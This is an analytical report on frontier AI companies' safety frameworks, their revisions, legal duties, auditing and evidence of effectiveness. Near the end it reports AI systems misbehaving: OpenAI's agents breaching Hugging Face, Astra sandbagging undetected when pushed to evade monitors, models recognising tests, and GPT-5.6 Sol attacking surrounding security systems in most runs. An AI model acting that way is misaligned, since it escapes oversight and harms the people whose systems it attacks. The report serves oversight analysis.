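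Older industries have methods for estimating the risk of events they have rarely or never seen. Nuclear engineers trace a possible accident back to its causes and forward to its consequences, and estimate the chance of each step. Researchers have begun to adapt this approach to AI. One project built nine models of cyber attacks. It first estimated how each step would go without AI, then used test results and other indicators to estimate how much AI changes it. Such estimates can show which steps matter most even when the final probability is very uncertain. This work is further along for cyber attacks than for loss of control, where there is little to base estimates on.

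Some established practices would need to be adapted for AI. European transport regulation requires a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. AI companies reason similarly when they compare a model with those already available. But even if each new model added only a little risk compared with the last, the total risk could rise a great deal.

Without failure statistics, a company has good reason to be unsure how much risk its model poses, but much less reason not to state how much risk it would accept. That is a decision about values, which the company can make before it has a reliable estimate. Stelling and colleagues argue that a company without a stated tolerance still sets one implicitly through the safeguards it chooses, where outsiders cannot easily examine it. A written tolerance would also let outsiders see when the company later accepted more risk.

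## What binds a company to its framework?

Most measures for managing the risks of general-purpose AI are voluntary, according to the International AI Safety Report. This lets a company change its rules as soon as it learns something new about its models, but it also lets the company drop a rule for worse reasons, such as cost or competition.

Anthropic put eight versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy into effect between September 2023 and May 2026, according to the log on its website (Anthropic, 2026). Some revisions added requirements, such as a new threshold in March 2025 for models that could substantially help moderately resourced states develop CBRN weapons.

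Other revisions loosened the policy. In 2024, Anthropic finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and the next version of the policy allowed six months. Anthropic said the shorter interval had led to rushed, lower-quality tests. In May 2025, the month it first switched on its ASL-3 protections, Anthropic stopped requiring ASL-3 security to protect against sophisticated insiders.

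These changes may all have been sensible, and Anthropic disclosed the late tests itself. But a company that is about to miss a voluntary requirement can change the requirement first, and anyone who later compares its conduct with the current text will find no breach.

### Who can change a framework

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the directors and has no financial stake in the company. The policy requires Anthropic to record what has changed and to publish each new version on or before the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no advance notice.

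The officer who proposes changes to the policy also interprets it and approves decisions to develop or release models. That officer cannot rewrite the policy without the board, but no government or other outside body has a veto.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group oversees the framework and recommends safeguards to the company's leadership. A committee of the board oversees the leadership's decisions. The body of the document sets no notice period for revisions.

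### When a rival is less careful

A company can also relax its safeguards without revising its framework, if the framework already allows for it. OpenAI's does. Another developer might release a model at OpenAI's High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may lower its own requirements for that type of risk, on three conditions:

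- OpenAI judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

The reasoning is that strict safeguards achieve less once an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of attempts to get help with a biological weapon, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop only 50%. Most attackers would go to the rival, so OpenAI could argue that lowering its figure to 90% adds little risk. It could argue much the same for 51%, which would still be more protective than the rival.

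The requirement to announce the change is probably the most useful of the conditions, because OpenAI cannot use the clause quietly without breaking its own rules. However, even without using the clause, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group considers the baseline risk from models that other companies have already released, among other factors, when it judges whether safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's rules do not require it to announce how much weight this risk receives.

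### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it made its central promise conditional on competitors' conduct. The original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. The October 2024 version kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

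Anthropic's original framework allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency caused by someone else's reckless AI development. Under a footnote added in October 2024, Anthropic might also lower its required safeguards if another frontier developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent measures.

| | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
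| If adequate protections are not ready | Pause development and deployment | Delay only in certain competitive situations |
| Whether rivals' conduct matters | Only as an exception | Yes, for every promise to delay |
| Aim | Keep the risk from Anthropic's own models acceptable | Carry out the company's own plan and recommend stricter measures for the whole industry |
| Protections for future models | AI Safety Levels, with later levels largely undefined | A strong argument that the model is safe |

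Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework commits the company to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. For now, that term means models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead, even without that argument.

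If Anthropic instead has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, can make a strong safety argument, it will delay until its own protections match or exceed theirs.

This leaves out the situation that seems most likely, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. In that case, Anthropic has promised to follow a procedure, but not to delay. If the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the company's risk report. The report must also compare Anthropic's models and protections with its competitors' and describe what the company has done to seek regulation.

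Anthropic still makes some promises regardless of what its competitors do, but these can fall well short of what it thinks necessary. For models that could help create novel biological weapons, it recommends that the industry adopt a standard of protection that would probably mean security at about level 4 on RAND's scale. For its own models of this kind, it promises to maintain protections at least as strong as ASL-3, a standard it designed mainly against criminals and other non-state attackers, and applies them to more kinds of use.

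In April 2026, version 3.1 clarified that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. It already had that freedom, since a company doesn't need a policy in order to pause. The old promise was meant to remove the option of continuing.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main argument is that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. That could leave the world less safe. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

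In the post announcing the new version, Anthropic (2026) also described what had gone wrong with the old one. The company had hoped that models would cross thresholds clearly enough to help it persuade governments and competitors to act. Instead, its models entered a "zone of ambiguity", where quick biological tests could no longer settle whether the risk was low or high. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

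Governments had meanwhile turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the protections that Anthropic expected to need at higher levels were probably more than any single company could provide. RAND considers its highest security level, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies.

Anthropic says it could have defined the higher safety levels loosely enough to comply easily, but that this would have defeated the purpose of the policy. It instead changed the promise openly before reaching those levels.

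It also credits the old policy with some successes. The company developed better classifiers because it had to meet the ASL-3 standard, and meeting the standard proved manageable. This is evidence that a voluntary commitment can change what a company does, at least when the burden of keeping it is moderate.

### The critics' reply

Critics object that Anthropic had made an unconditional promise. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, one commenter argues that if Anthropic had meant to pause only if others adopted equivalent policies, it could have written that. The commenter says the old text was very clear about when Anthropic would pause, and calls the change to a conditional policy "massive". The old promise was never wholly unconditional, because it had exceptions for reckless rivals, but it applied by default, while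 the new one applies only in the two situations that Anthropic describes.

People value a promise to pause because they expect it to hold even when pausing would hurt the company. If the company can withdraw the promise once that moment seems near, the promise was worth less than it appeared. Anthropic can truthfully reply that it always called the policy a living document, so readers knew it might change, but that doesn't fully answer the objection.

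The timing lends this some support. Two weeks before publishing version 3.0, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Under the old policy, crossing that threshold would have required the company to identify the main risks of a model pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had dealt with them. The timing also fits Anthropic's account, since a company that wants to correct an unrealistic commitment honestly should do so before it applies.

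Whether the change was justified depends mostly on what would happen if Anthropic paused alone. Its argument holds only if competitors would carry on and the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier. The first claim is plausible, but the second is much harder for outsiders to accept on the company's word, because Anthropic has a commercial interest in believing it and any competitor could say the same about itself.

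If every developer adopted Anthropic's new conditional terms and the race were close, one careless company would be enough to release all the others from any duty to delay. The terms could help preserve high standards that every company already meets, but they would do little to get companies to meet them. Even if every company met them, each would need strong evidence about its competitors' protections, and Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

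Anthropic has continued to revise the new policy. In April 2026, it found the wording of the policy's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons too broad, and it changed the threshold the following month, in version 3.3.

### OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's framework came under pressure in the summer of 2026, after the company's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed a broader approach than the existing framework and would "evolve" the document. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* called this a rewrite and reported that, according to OpenAI, the breach was not the only reason for it.

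OpenAI changed its practices before it changed the text of its framework. It paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. It required stronger isolation for any program that runs code written by a model. It also extended its monitoring, which had not covered all training and use of models with tools. If the new system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the activity it covers.

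Parts of this go beyond anything in the 2025 framework, and OpenAI accepted considerable cost and delay. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* quotes OpenAI's safety lead, Mia Glaese, as saying that the company was "very far from everything running back to normal". A company can evidently take strong measures that no written rule requires. But it can end them when it likes, and nobody can hold OpenAI to these measures as framework commitments unless OpenAI writes them into its framework.

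In the framework, OpenAI had promised to handle this situation by halting development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. It had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September 2026 that the company's new model, Astra, had reached the Critical level. It also described the safeguards OpenAI considered necessary. The post linked to the framework OpenAI had announced in 2025, so the update the company had expected seems not to have come before this announcement.

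This does not prove that OpenAI broke its rule. The company said on 7 August that Astra might be Critical and stopped a significant amount of work on it, but let some training and testing continue under stricter security. It made the formal finding only when it was ready to publish the safeguards. OpenAI decides when a model has reached the Critical level, so it also largely decides when the duty to halt begins.

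OpenAI appears not to have published a rewritten framework by 18 November 2026, when its *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's approach to research, internal use and public release.

There is also a dispute about who was responsible for the framework by then. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists. Whether it does matters for adherence, because people have to carry out the framework.

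### What the law adds

California, New York and the European Union now place legal duties on the developers of the most capable models. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act deal with frameworks directly. The EU's AI Act requires developers to assess and mitigate serious risks, and they can comply by following a Code of Practice, which includes writing a framework.

| | California, SB 53 | EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | New York, RAISE Act |
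|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers with a model trained on more than 10²⁶ computing operations and annual revenue above $500 million | Providers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Large frontier developers, defined much as in California |
| Must a framework exist? | Yes | Yes, for those that follow the Code | Yes |
| Must it be public? | Yes, with some redactions | The regulator receives it; the public gets a summary where necessary | Yes, with some redactions |
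| Must the company follow it? | Yes | Yes, under the Code | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

The penalties differ greatly in size. SB 53's framework duty applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so a single fine cannot exceed 0.2% of a company's yearly revenue. Under the AI Act, a company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million.

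Signing the EU Code is voluntary, although Anthropic mentions it among the rules that have started to require frameworks. A provider that does not sign must show another way that it meets the Act's requirements. More than two dozen companies had signed by December 2025, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. IBM and Mistral AI also signed. METR does not list either as having a framework, but the Code commits them to writing one if their models count as posing systemic risk. Meta, which has a framework, had not signed.

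### Does the law decide what a framework contains?

SB 53 requires a company's framework to describe, among other things, how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, applies mitigations, protects model weights, uses outside assessors and manages the risks of using its models internally. But the company chooses the thresholds and how strong the mitigations must be. A company that promised to act only after a model had become extremely dangerous could comply with the law by keeping that promise.

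SB 53 also lets companies change their frameworks, but they must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change. A company could therefore drop a promise to pause, explain why, and still comply with the law. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect.

That promise may never have been legally binding, because Anthropic keeps its legal commitments in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework and calls the Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Anthropic has a practical reason to separate the two documents, since it uses "catastrophic risk" to mean dangers such as threats to humanity's existence, while California's definition starts at a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. As a result, the policy the public knows best may not be the one a regulator enforces.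 California could perhaps argue that both documents count because SB 53 defines a framework broadly, but that argument might not succeed.

OpenAI also has a separate document for its regulatory obligations. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* states that risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle". A regulator would find it hard to prove that a company had broken a commitment worded with "may". A law that punishes broken promises gives companies a reason to promise less or use vaguer wording, unless the law also sets a minimum.

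The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version removed the ban and follows California's approach, so it mainly requires companies to follow the frameworks they write.

The EU's rules specify the most about what a framework must contain. Companies that follow the Code must address CBRN weapons, cyber attacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They must define measurable levels of risk, explain why they consider a given level acceptable, and not proceed if the risk is above it. Companies propose the acceptable level themselves, but the AI Act also requires them to mitigate systemic risks regardless of what they have written, and the European Commission can demand further safeguards or have a model withdrawn from the market. Of the three sets of rules, only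 the EU's would let a regulator find that a company had followed its framework and still done too little.

How regulators will use these powers is still unclear. The 2026 Report said it was too early to assess in detail how the new requirements would affect companies' practices or the risks. It came out about a month after SB 53 took effect and six months before the Commission could impose fines under the rules for general-purpose models. No fine for breaking a framework appears to have become public since, and New York cannot impose one before 2027.

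## Can outsiders check whether a company follows its framework?

Outsiders can check some of the promises in a framework, mostly promises to publish something, but very little about testing, security or internal decisions. In the 2026 Report, Bengio and colleagues write that external assessments of developers' compliance with their frameworks "so far remain limited". They say this is partly because most frameworks are recent, little information is public, and there are no standardised external audits.

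Even when a law requires a company to follow its framework, a regulator still has to find out what the company did.

### The caution in each edition

The January 2025 edition made no finding about adherence, since few companies had a framework. It warned more generally that companies' own risk assessments were essential but not enough for proper oversight, and that outside audits would need more resources, expertise and access than auditors then had.

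In the Second Key Update, Bengio and colleagues wrote that many framework measures are voluntary, which may be a limitation. They gave the example of companies' earlier promises to the White House, which were kept unevenly according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) by Wang, Huang and colleagues.

The 2026 Report infers from the same study that adherence to voluntary commitments is "likely to vary between companies and domains". It also says that nobody yet knows how far companies are meeting their commitments, what stops them from doing so fully, or how they fit their frameworks into the rest of their risk management.

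None of the editions claims that companies are breaking their frameworks, or that they are keeping them.

One of the three causes, the newness of the frameworks, should matter less with time. By late 2026, Anthropic's framework was three years old and most of the others were well over a year old. But frequent revisions partly offset this, because an assessor first has to establish which version applied when a decision was made. The other two causes will remain until companies publish more and somebody sets up audits.

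### What an outsider would need to see

A company might promise to test every new model, compare the results with a threshold, add safeguards before release and protect the weights. Outsiders would need different evidence to check each promise.

| Step | Evidence that the company kept its promise | What the public typically gets |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Every test, with dates, model versions and the effort spent on elicitation | Selected results |
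| Threshold decision | A record from the time of who decided, on what evidence, and who objected | The conclusion, sometimes with reasons |
| Safeguards | The settings of the live product and how often they fail | A description and some test results |
| Weight security | Access logs, inspections and the results of attempted thefts | An outline of the controls |

Most of what the public learns about testing comes from system cards, and the company chooses what to include in them. Bengio and colleagues cite research showing that evaluation reports leave out details, which makes them hard to interpret. For example, a low score on a biology test is much stronger evidence that a model lacks the tested ability if specialists spent weeks trying to raise the score than if somebody ran the test once.

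Outsiders can rarely fill such gaps by repeating the tests. They usually have access only to a model's inputs and outputs, so they cannot retrain it or look inside it. They also cannot build a comparable model, because training one costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Bengio and colleagues add that leading companies have internal systems more capable than those they offer the public. A promise about development or internal use may therefore concern a model that no outsider has used.

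A company's decision about whether a model has crossed a threshold is harder to check than its tests, because careful people can draw different conclusions from the same results. When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.7, it set aside a literal reading of its upper threshold, and outsiders know this only because Anthropic disclosed it. If a company did the same without saying so, outsiders could not tell from its published conclusion that it had departed from its framework's text.

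Safeguards on a released model are the easiest step for outsiders to test without the company's help. xAI, for example, sets a limit of 1 in 20 on the share of restricted questions a model answers. If an outsider asked 59 such questions and the model refused them all, that would be fairly good evidence that the model was within the limit, because a model that answered exactly 5% of restricted questions would refuse 59 in a row slightly less than 5% of the time.

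This test has two problems. xAI's biology and chemistry questions are not public, so an outsider's questions might be easier for the model to refuse than xAI's. An outsider who asks dozens of questions about weapons may also well lose their account. Bengio and colleagues note that developers can hinder useful safety research when they cut off users who appear malicious. Some researchers therefore want legal "safe harbours" that protect people who test models in good faith.

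A successful jailbreak does not by itself show that a company has breached its framework. Few companies have promised a particular failure rate, and a company can follow its procedure exactly and still miss a weakness.

Weight security is the hardest step to check from outside. Publishing a detailed account of the defences would help a thief, and the absence of a known theft proves little, although a known theft might show that a company broke its promise. Somebody trustworthy therefore has to inspect the systems in private. The 2025 edition describes proposals for auditing models this way, including secure computing environments that would hide the weights from the auditor and the details of the audit from the developer.

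Some companies also publish transparency reports, which describe how they manage risk in general. These can show that a company has a safety committee, for example, but not whether the committee met before a particular launch. Neither a system card nor a transparency report has to give evidence for each promise in a framework. Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro comes closer, because it goes through the risk domains in Google's framework.

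### How companies kept their promises to the White House

With so little direct evidence on frameworks, the International AI Safety Report relies on the record of an earlier set of promises. In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more joined that September and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to:

- test their models for dangerous abilities, with help from outsiders
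- share information about risks with governments and each other
- protect model weights
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- help people identify AI-generated audio and images
- report publicly on what their models can and cannot do
- research risks to society
- use AI to address problems such as climate change and cancer

Wang and colleagues divided these into 30 yes-or-no criteria, most of which closely follow the wording of the commitments. Two researchers independently scored each of the 16 companies on each criterion, using only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

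The average score was 53%. OpenAI had the highest, 83%, and Apple the lowest, 13%. Eight of the sixteen companies are also among the twelve with frameworks:

| Company | All commitments | Weight security |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 67% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 67% |
| Google | 77% | 33% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 67% |
| Amazon | 67% | 33% |
| Meta | 67% | 0% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 0% |
| Cohere | 43% | 0% |

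The top six are the companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, at the end of 2024. They averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten. They may have scored higher because they behaved better or only because they published more.

Companies scored highest on the commitment to identify AI-generated content, with an average of 92%. But half of them made no audio or image models and got full marks because the commitment did not apply to them. The eight that did make such models averaged 84%, which was still higher than the average for any other commitment.

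The companies did worst on protecting model weights. The study's abstract gives their average score as 17% and its results section gives 22.9%, but only the lower figure matches the individual scores. Eleven companies scored zero, three met two of the three criteria, and two met one, for a total of 8 points out of a possible 48, or 17%.

Anthropic was the only company to mention a programme against insider threats. OpenAI and Microsoft described secure research environments and controls on access. Wang and colleagues argue that other companies could disclose at least as much without helping thieves, since each criterion was met by at least one company.

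The difference between the best and worst areas is probably exaggerated, because a company with no image model scored 100% on labelling images, while a company that largely does not develop models could score zero on protecting weights. Meta's zero is also hard to interpret, because the promise covered proprietary and unreleased weights, and Meta published the weights of its main models.

### Why this is weak evidence about frameworks

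The White House study covered different promises and an earlier period. Its evidence ends in December 2024, when probably only five of the twelve companies had a framework, and the study omits four of the twelve (Magic, Naver, G42 and xAI). A company's support for AI education or cancer research is almost no evidence of whether it will delay a dangerous model.

Some of the White House promises resemble those in frameworks, particularly on testing and the security of model weights. Many of the same companies made them, under similar commercial pressure and with no penalty for breaking them. It is therefore reasonable to expect adherence to frameworks to be somewhat uneven, as the 2026 Report does, but not to predict how a particular company will behave.

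Wang and colleagues also had to decide what counted as "advancing privacy" or "protecting children". They gave Meta credit for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Many framework promises are more specific, so a similar study of frameworks could give companies higher or lower scores, depending on how literally the researchers read the text.

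A zero in the study means the researchers did not find enough published evidence. The company may have broken its promise or kept it without telling anybody. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, so staying silent did not in itself break most of the others. The researchers also excluded leaks, news reports and outside analysis, which gave each company considerable control over its own score.

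A company's silence is stronger evidence of inaction in some areas than in others. A company that pays outsiders to report flaws has good reason to advertise it, because nobody can claim a reward they haven't heard of, so the eight companies that scored zero on this commitment probably had little in place. A company with excellent security for its model weights has good reasons to keep quiet about it, so a zero there is much less informative.

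A high score also cannot show that the promise changed what a company did, since the company might have been testing its models and labelling its images anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did for each commitment six months after making it, partly to show whether they changed their behaviour.

### What organisations told the OECD

The other indirect evidence comes from the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative with its own code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. According to the OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?*, the reporting framework that began in February 2025 was the first international, voluntary tool for organisations to report their practices against that code. The analysis covers 20 organisations, but the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* counts 25 reports in the first round, so some may have arrived too late to be included.

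The organisations answered questions about how they identify and manage risks, govern themselves, label AI content and support safety research. The OECD (2025) named Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the participants, as well as the Japanese companies NTT and Fujitsu and the software company Salesforce. Advisory, research and educational institutions also took part. Many participants therefore have no frontier safety framework, so an average across all of them is a poor guide to the companies that have one.

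The OECD's own account is fairly positive. It found that many organisations were developing increasingly sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risk, such as adversarial testing (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave). Its *G7 HAIP report insights for AI governance and risk management* describes a cultural shift towards voluntary transparency, but finds that approaches to identifying and evaluating risk vary as much as the concerns behind them.

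Bengio and colleagues take a more cautious point from the same analysis, which found that most organisations combined numerical measures with expert judgement, but few disclosed their full methods or systematically checked whether their documented controls matched what happened in practice. If a company has not made that comparison, an outsider cannot make it by reading the company's documents.

The White House study by Wang and colleagues judged companies on what they had chosen to publish, while the OECD analysed answers to a common set of questions. This makes the organisations easier to compare, but the OECD analysis has a different weakness. It relies on organisations' descriptions of themselves, and only those willing to answer took part, so it is evidence of their openness more than of their conduct.

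### Alleged departures in 2025 and 2026

Several companies have faced accusations about particular models.

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but did not publish a model card until weeks later. That August, TIME reported that 60 British parliamentarians had accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google, which had earlier described the March release as experimental, replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including the British government's AI Security Institute, had examined the model. The accusation concerned the Seoul promise of openness, and the delay does not show that Google skipped any test in its own framework.

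xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without the evaluation results its framework had promised. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to the company, replied that xAI had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, and a model card followed in August. Anyone with a calendar could establish that the card was late. Whether the tests came before the release, outsiders had to take on trust.

The dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 was about what the company's framework meant. OpenAI had treated the model as High for cyber attacks. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that under the framework this rating also required safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developers' intentions, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. If so, OpenAI might also have broken California's Senate Bill 53. OpenAI answered that the requirement applied only to models that could also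 act on their own over long periods, which it believed this one could not do. It acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous, and told Fortune it was confident it had complied with the law.

OpenAI's reading is possible, but writing a rule in advance is less useful if the company interprets an ambiguity in its own favour after building the model. An outside auditor would have had to decide what the sentence meant before examining any evidence about the model.

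Two cases from the companies' own accounts show how much outsiders depend on disclosure. Outsiders probably would not have known about Anthropic's late tests in 2024 if the company had not admitted to them. The public still does not know what OpenAI's staff believed about Astra between the company's first warning and its formal finding that the model was Critical, so outsiders cannot tell whether the duty to halt development should have begun earlier.

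The Midas Project could make its case because OpenAI had published both its framework and the model's classification. Critics of a company that publishes neither have much less evidence, so the number of accusations against a company would be a bad measure of how well it follows its framework.

### Newer ways of checking

Outside reviewers have begun to examine the arguments companies make about risk. In 2025, METR reviewed a pilot report in which Anthropic assessed whether its models might sabotage the company's work. METR broadly agreed that the risk was very low, though it disagreed with parts of the argument. In some circumstances, Anthropic's 2026 policy calls for outside reviewers to receive a risk report with few or no redactions and to comment on it publicly.

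Such a review can reveal a weak argument, a conclusion that goes beyond the evidence, or a redaction that hides something important. That makes it most useful for checking the threshold decision. But the reviewers work from the company's own account, so the report could still be convincing if a team ran a test badly or left out an awkward result.

Third-party evaluators could see more if AI companies embedded them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed this in an essay on 12 September 2026. He committed Anthropic to doing so, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI.

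An evaluator embedded in the company during development could see which tests staff ran, which they dropped and when management received the results. The evaluator could also examine models that are never released to the public. In a case like Astra's, the evaluator might be able to say whether the evidence for a Critical rating was already strong before the company made the rating official.

How much the public learns from this depends on the terms. Evaluators need to be free to choose what they examine and to report problems without the company's permission. If the company can end the arrangement at any time, they have a reason to be lenient. People who work beside a team for months may also come to share its assumptions, a familiar problem for bank supervisors. A pledge to admit evaluators is also a voluntary commitment, so someone will have to check whether the company keeps it.

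Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, all of which have frameworks, signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An audit of internal controls would come close to testing whether a company follows its framework, because the auditor could find out whether a required approval took place or whether staff could get around a security rule.

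The company's directors would probably be the first to learn whether it follows its framework. This is useful because a board may not know that a product team has skipped a step. But the accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so outsiders would benefit only if the auditor's findings, including the bad ones, became public.

Illinois has gone further by requiring audits by law from 2028. A company cannot withdraw from a compulsory audit when it expects a bad result, as it can from the other arrangements. The audit could also cover steps that outsiders cannot otherwise see, such as controlling access to weights, if the auditor can inspect the systems rather than rely on interviews and documents.

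An auditor can check whether a company kept a specific promise, such as testing a model every six months, but can check little if the promise is vague. Companies also replace their leading models within months, so a delayed audit may describe how a company treated a model that few people still use. The audit could still show whether the company habitually ignores its own rules, and staff may keep better records if they know an auditor will come.

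California's auditor registry covers auditors, so an entry in it is not evidence that any company has kept its promises. The public can learn from a registry who does this work and, if auditors must disclose them, their qualifications and financial ties. Those disclosures would help people judge auditors' independence, because the people who know most about testing frontier models have often worked for the companies that build them or hope to do so.

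Auditors will also need a common method. One might accept a company's statement that it tried hard to draw out a model's abilities, while another might ask for the logs and repeat part of the test. Both could report that a company had followed its framework, and a reader who saw only their verdicts would not know that one was based on much stronger evidence.

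## Is there evidence that frameworks reduce risk?

Some evidence suggests that frameworks influence what companies do, but very little shows that they reduce harm. The 2026 Report states that the effectiveness of frameworks "is uncertain". According to the Report, a framework can help manage risks that have a credible pathway to harm, but its practical effect depends on how well and how fully the company implements it.

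### Reasons for the uncertainty

It is hard to tell whether frameworks reduce risk, partly because companies have few metrics in common. If one company's model refuses 90% of dangerous requests and another's refuses 95% of a different set, nobody can tell which company is better protected. The Second Key Update adds that companies develop and release models so quickly that researchers struggle to test safeguards under realistic conditions.

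Incidents could supply some of the missing evidence, but companies make little use of them. Bengio and colleagues cite research finding that even leading companies with frameworks often have no system for connecting incidents to their safety documents. Such a company may fix the immediate fault without identifying which assumption in its framework was wrong. Researchers and policymakers have discussed more systematic incident reporting as an option, according to the 2026 edition.

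A further reason is that a company accepts some residual risk whenever it releases a model, and without standardised audits, outsiders have no established way to check that decision before the release.

### What has to go right

For a framework to prevent a particular harm, five things have to happen:

1. The framework covers the risk.
2. The company's tests detect the dangerous capability.
3. The test result triggers the threshold.
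4. The company applies the required safeguard.
5. The safeguard works.

A framework can be fairly good at every step and still fail often. If each of the five steps succeeded 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five would succeed only 59% of the time. Nobody has measured the real figures, which surely differ between companies and risks.

OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023, well before its models approached the most dangerous levels the framework defined. The framework already listed cyber attacks among the risks to track, so OpenAI had identified this danger more than two years before it had a model that posed it.

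Other risks get less attention. Bengio and colleagues give unlawful surveillance and non-consensual intimate imagery as examples. Under the 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI fully tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe and new, and if the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. Requiring a risk to be measurable is awkward because a danger that nobody knows how to test for gets no threshold. OpenAI put three such abilities on a separate list for further research, all of which could let a model defeat the rest of the framework: acting for long periods without human direction, deliberately doing badly in tests, and undermining safeguards.

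**Detection.** OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra are good evidence that a company can detect a dangerous capability before release. Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. Expert-led assessments gave similar results.

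Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which is evidence against this step. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected as a result. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra could deliberately underperform without being caught when testers pushed it to evade the company's monitors. This does little to undermine Astra's own rating, because a model cannot fake a working attack. It gives more reason to doubt a low score from a later model, which could be hiding an ability.

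Thresholds have led companies to act several times, including the biological safeguards of 2025 and the measures for Astra. However, these cases are a biased sample, because companies announce that they have crossed a threshold, but outsiders rarely hear about borderline results that a company decided to treat as safe. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence rather than letting test scores decide automatically. This helps when a test is misleading, but it also makes a lenient decision harder to recognise.

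The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face is the clearest evidence that a company can have a suitable safeguard and not use it where it is needed. Based on retrospective tests, OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the breach.

In OpenAI's tests of whether its safeguards withstand attempts to jailbreak a model for cyber attacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. About four-fifths fewer requests therefore got through with Astra. OpenAI also built a test, based on the July breach, that let a model attack the security systems around it instead of solving its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of runs, and Astra never did.

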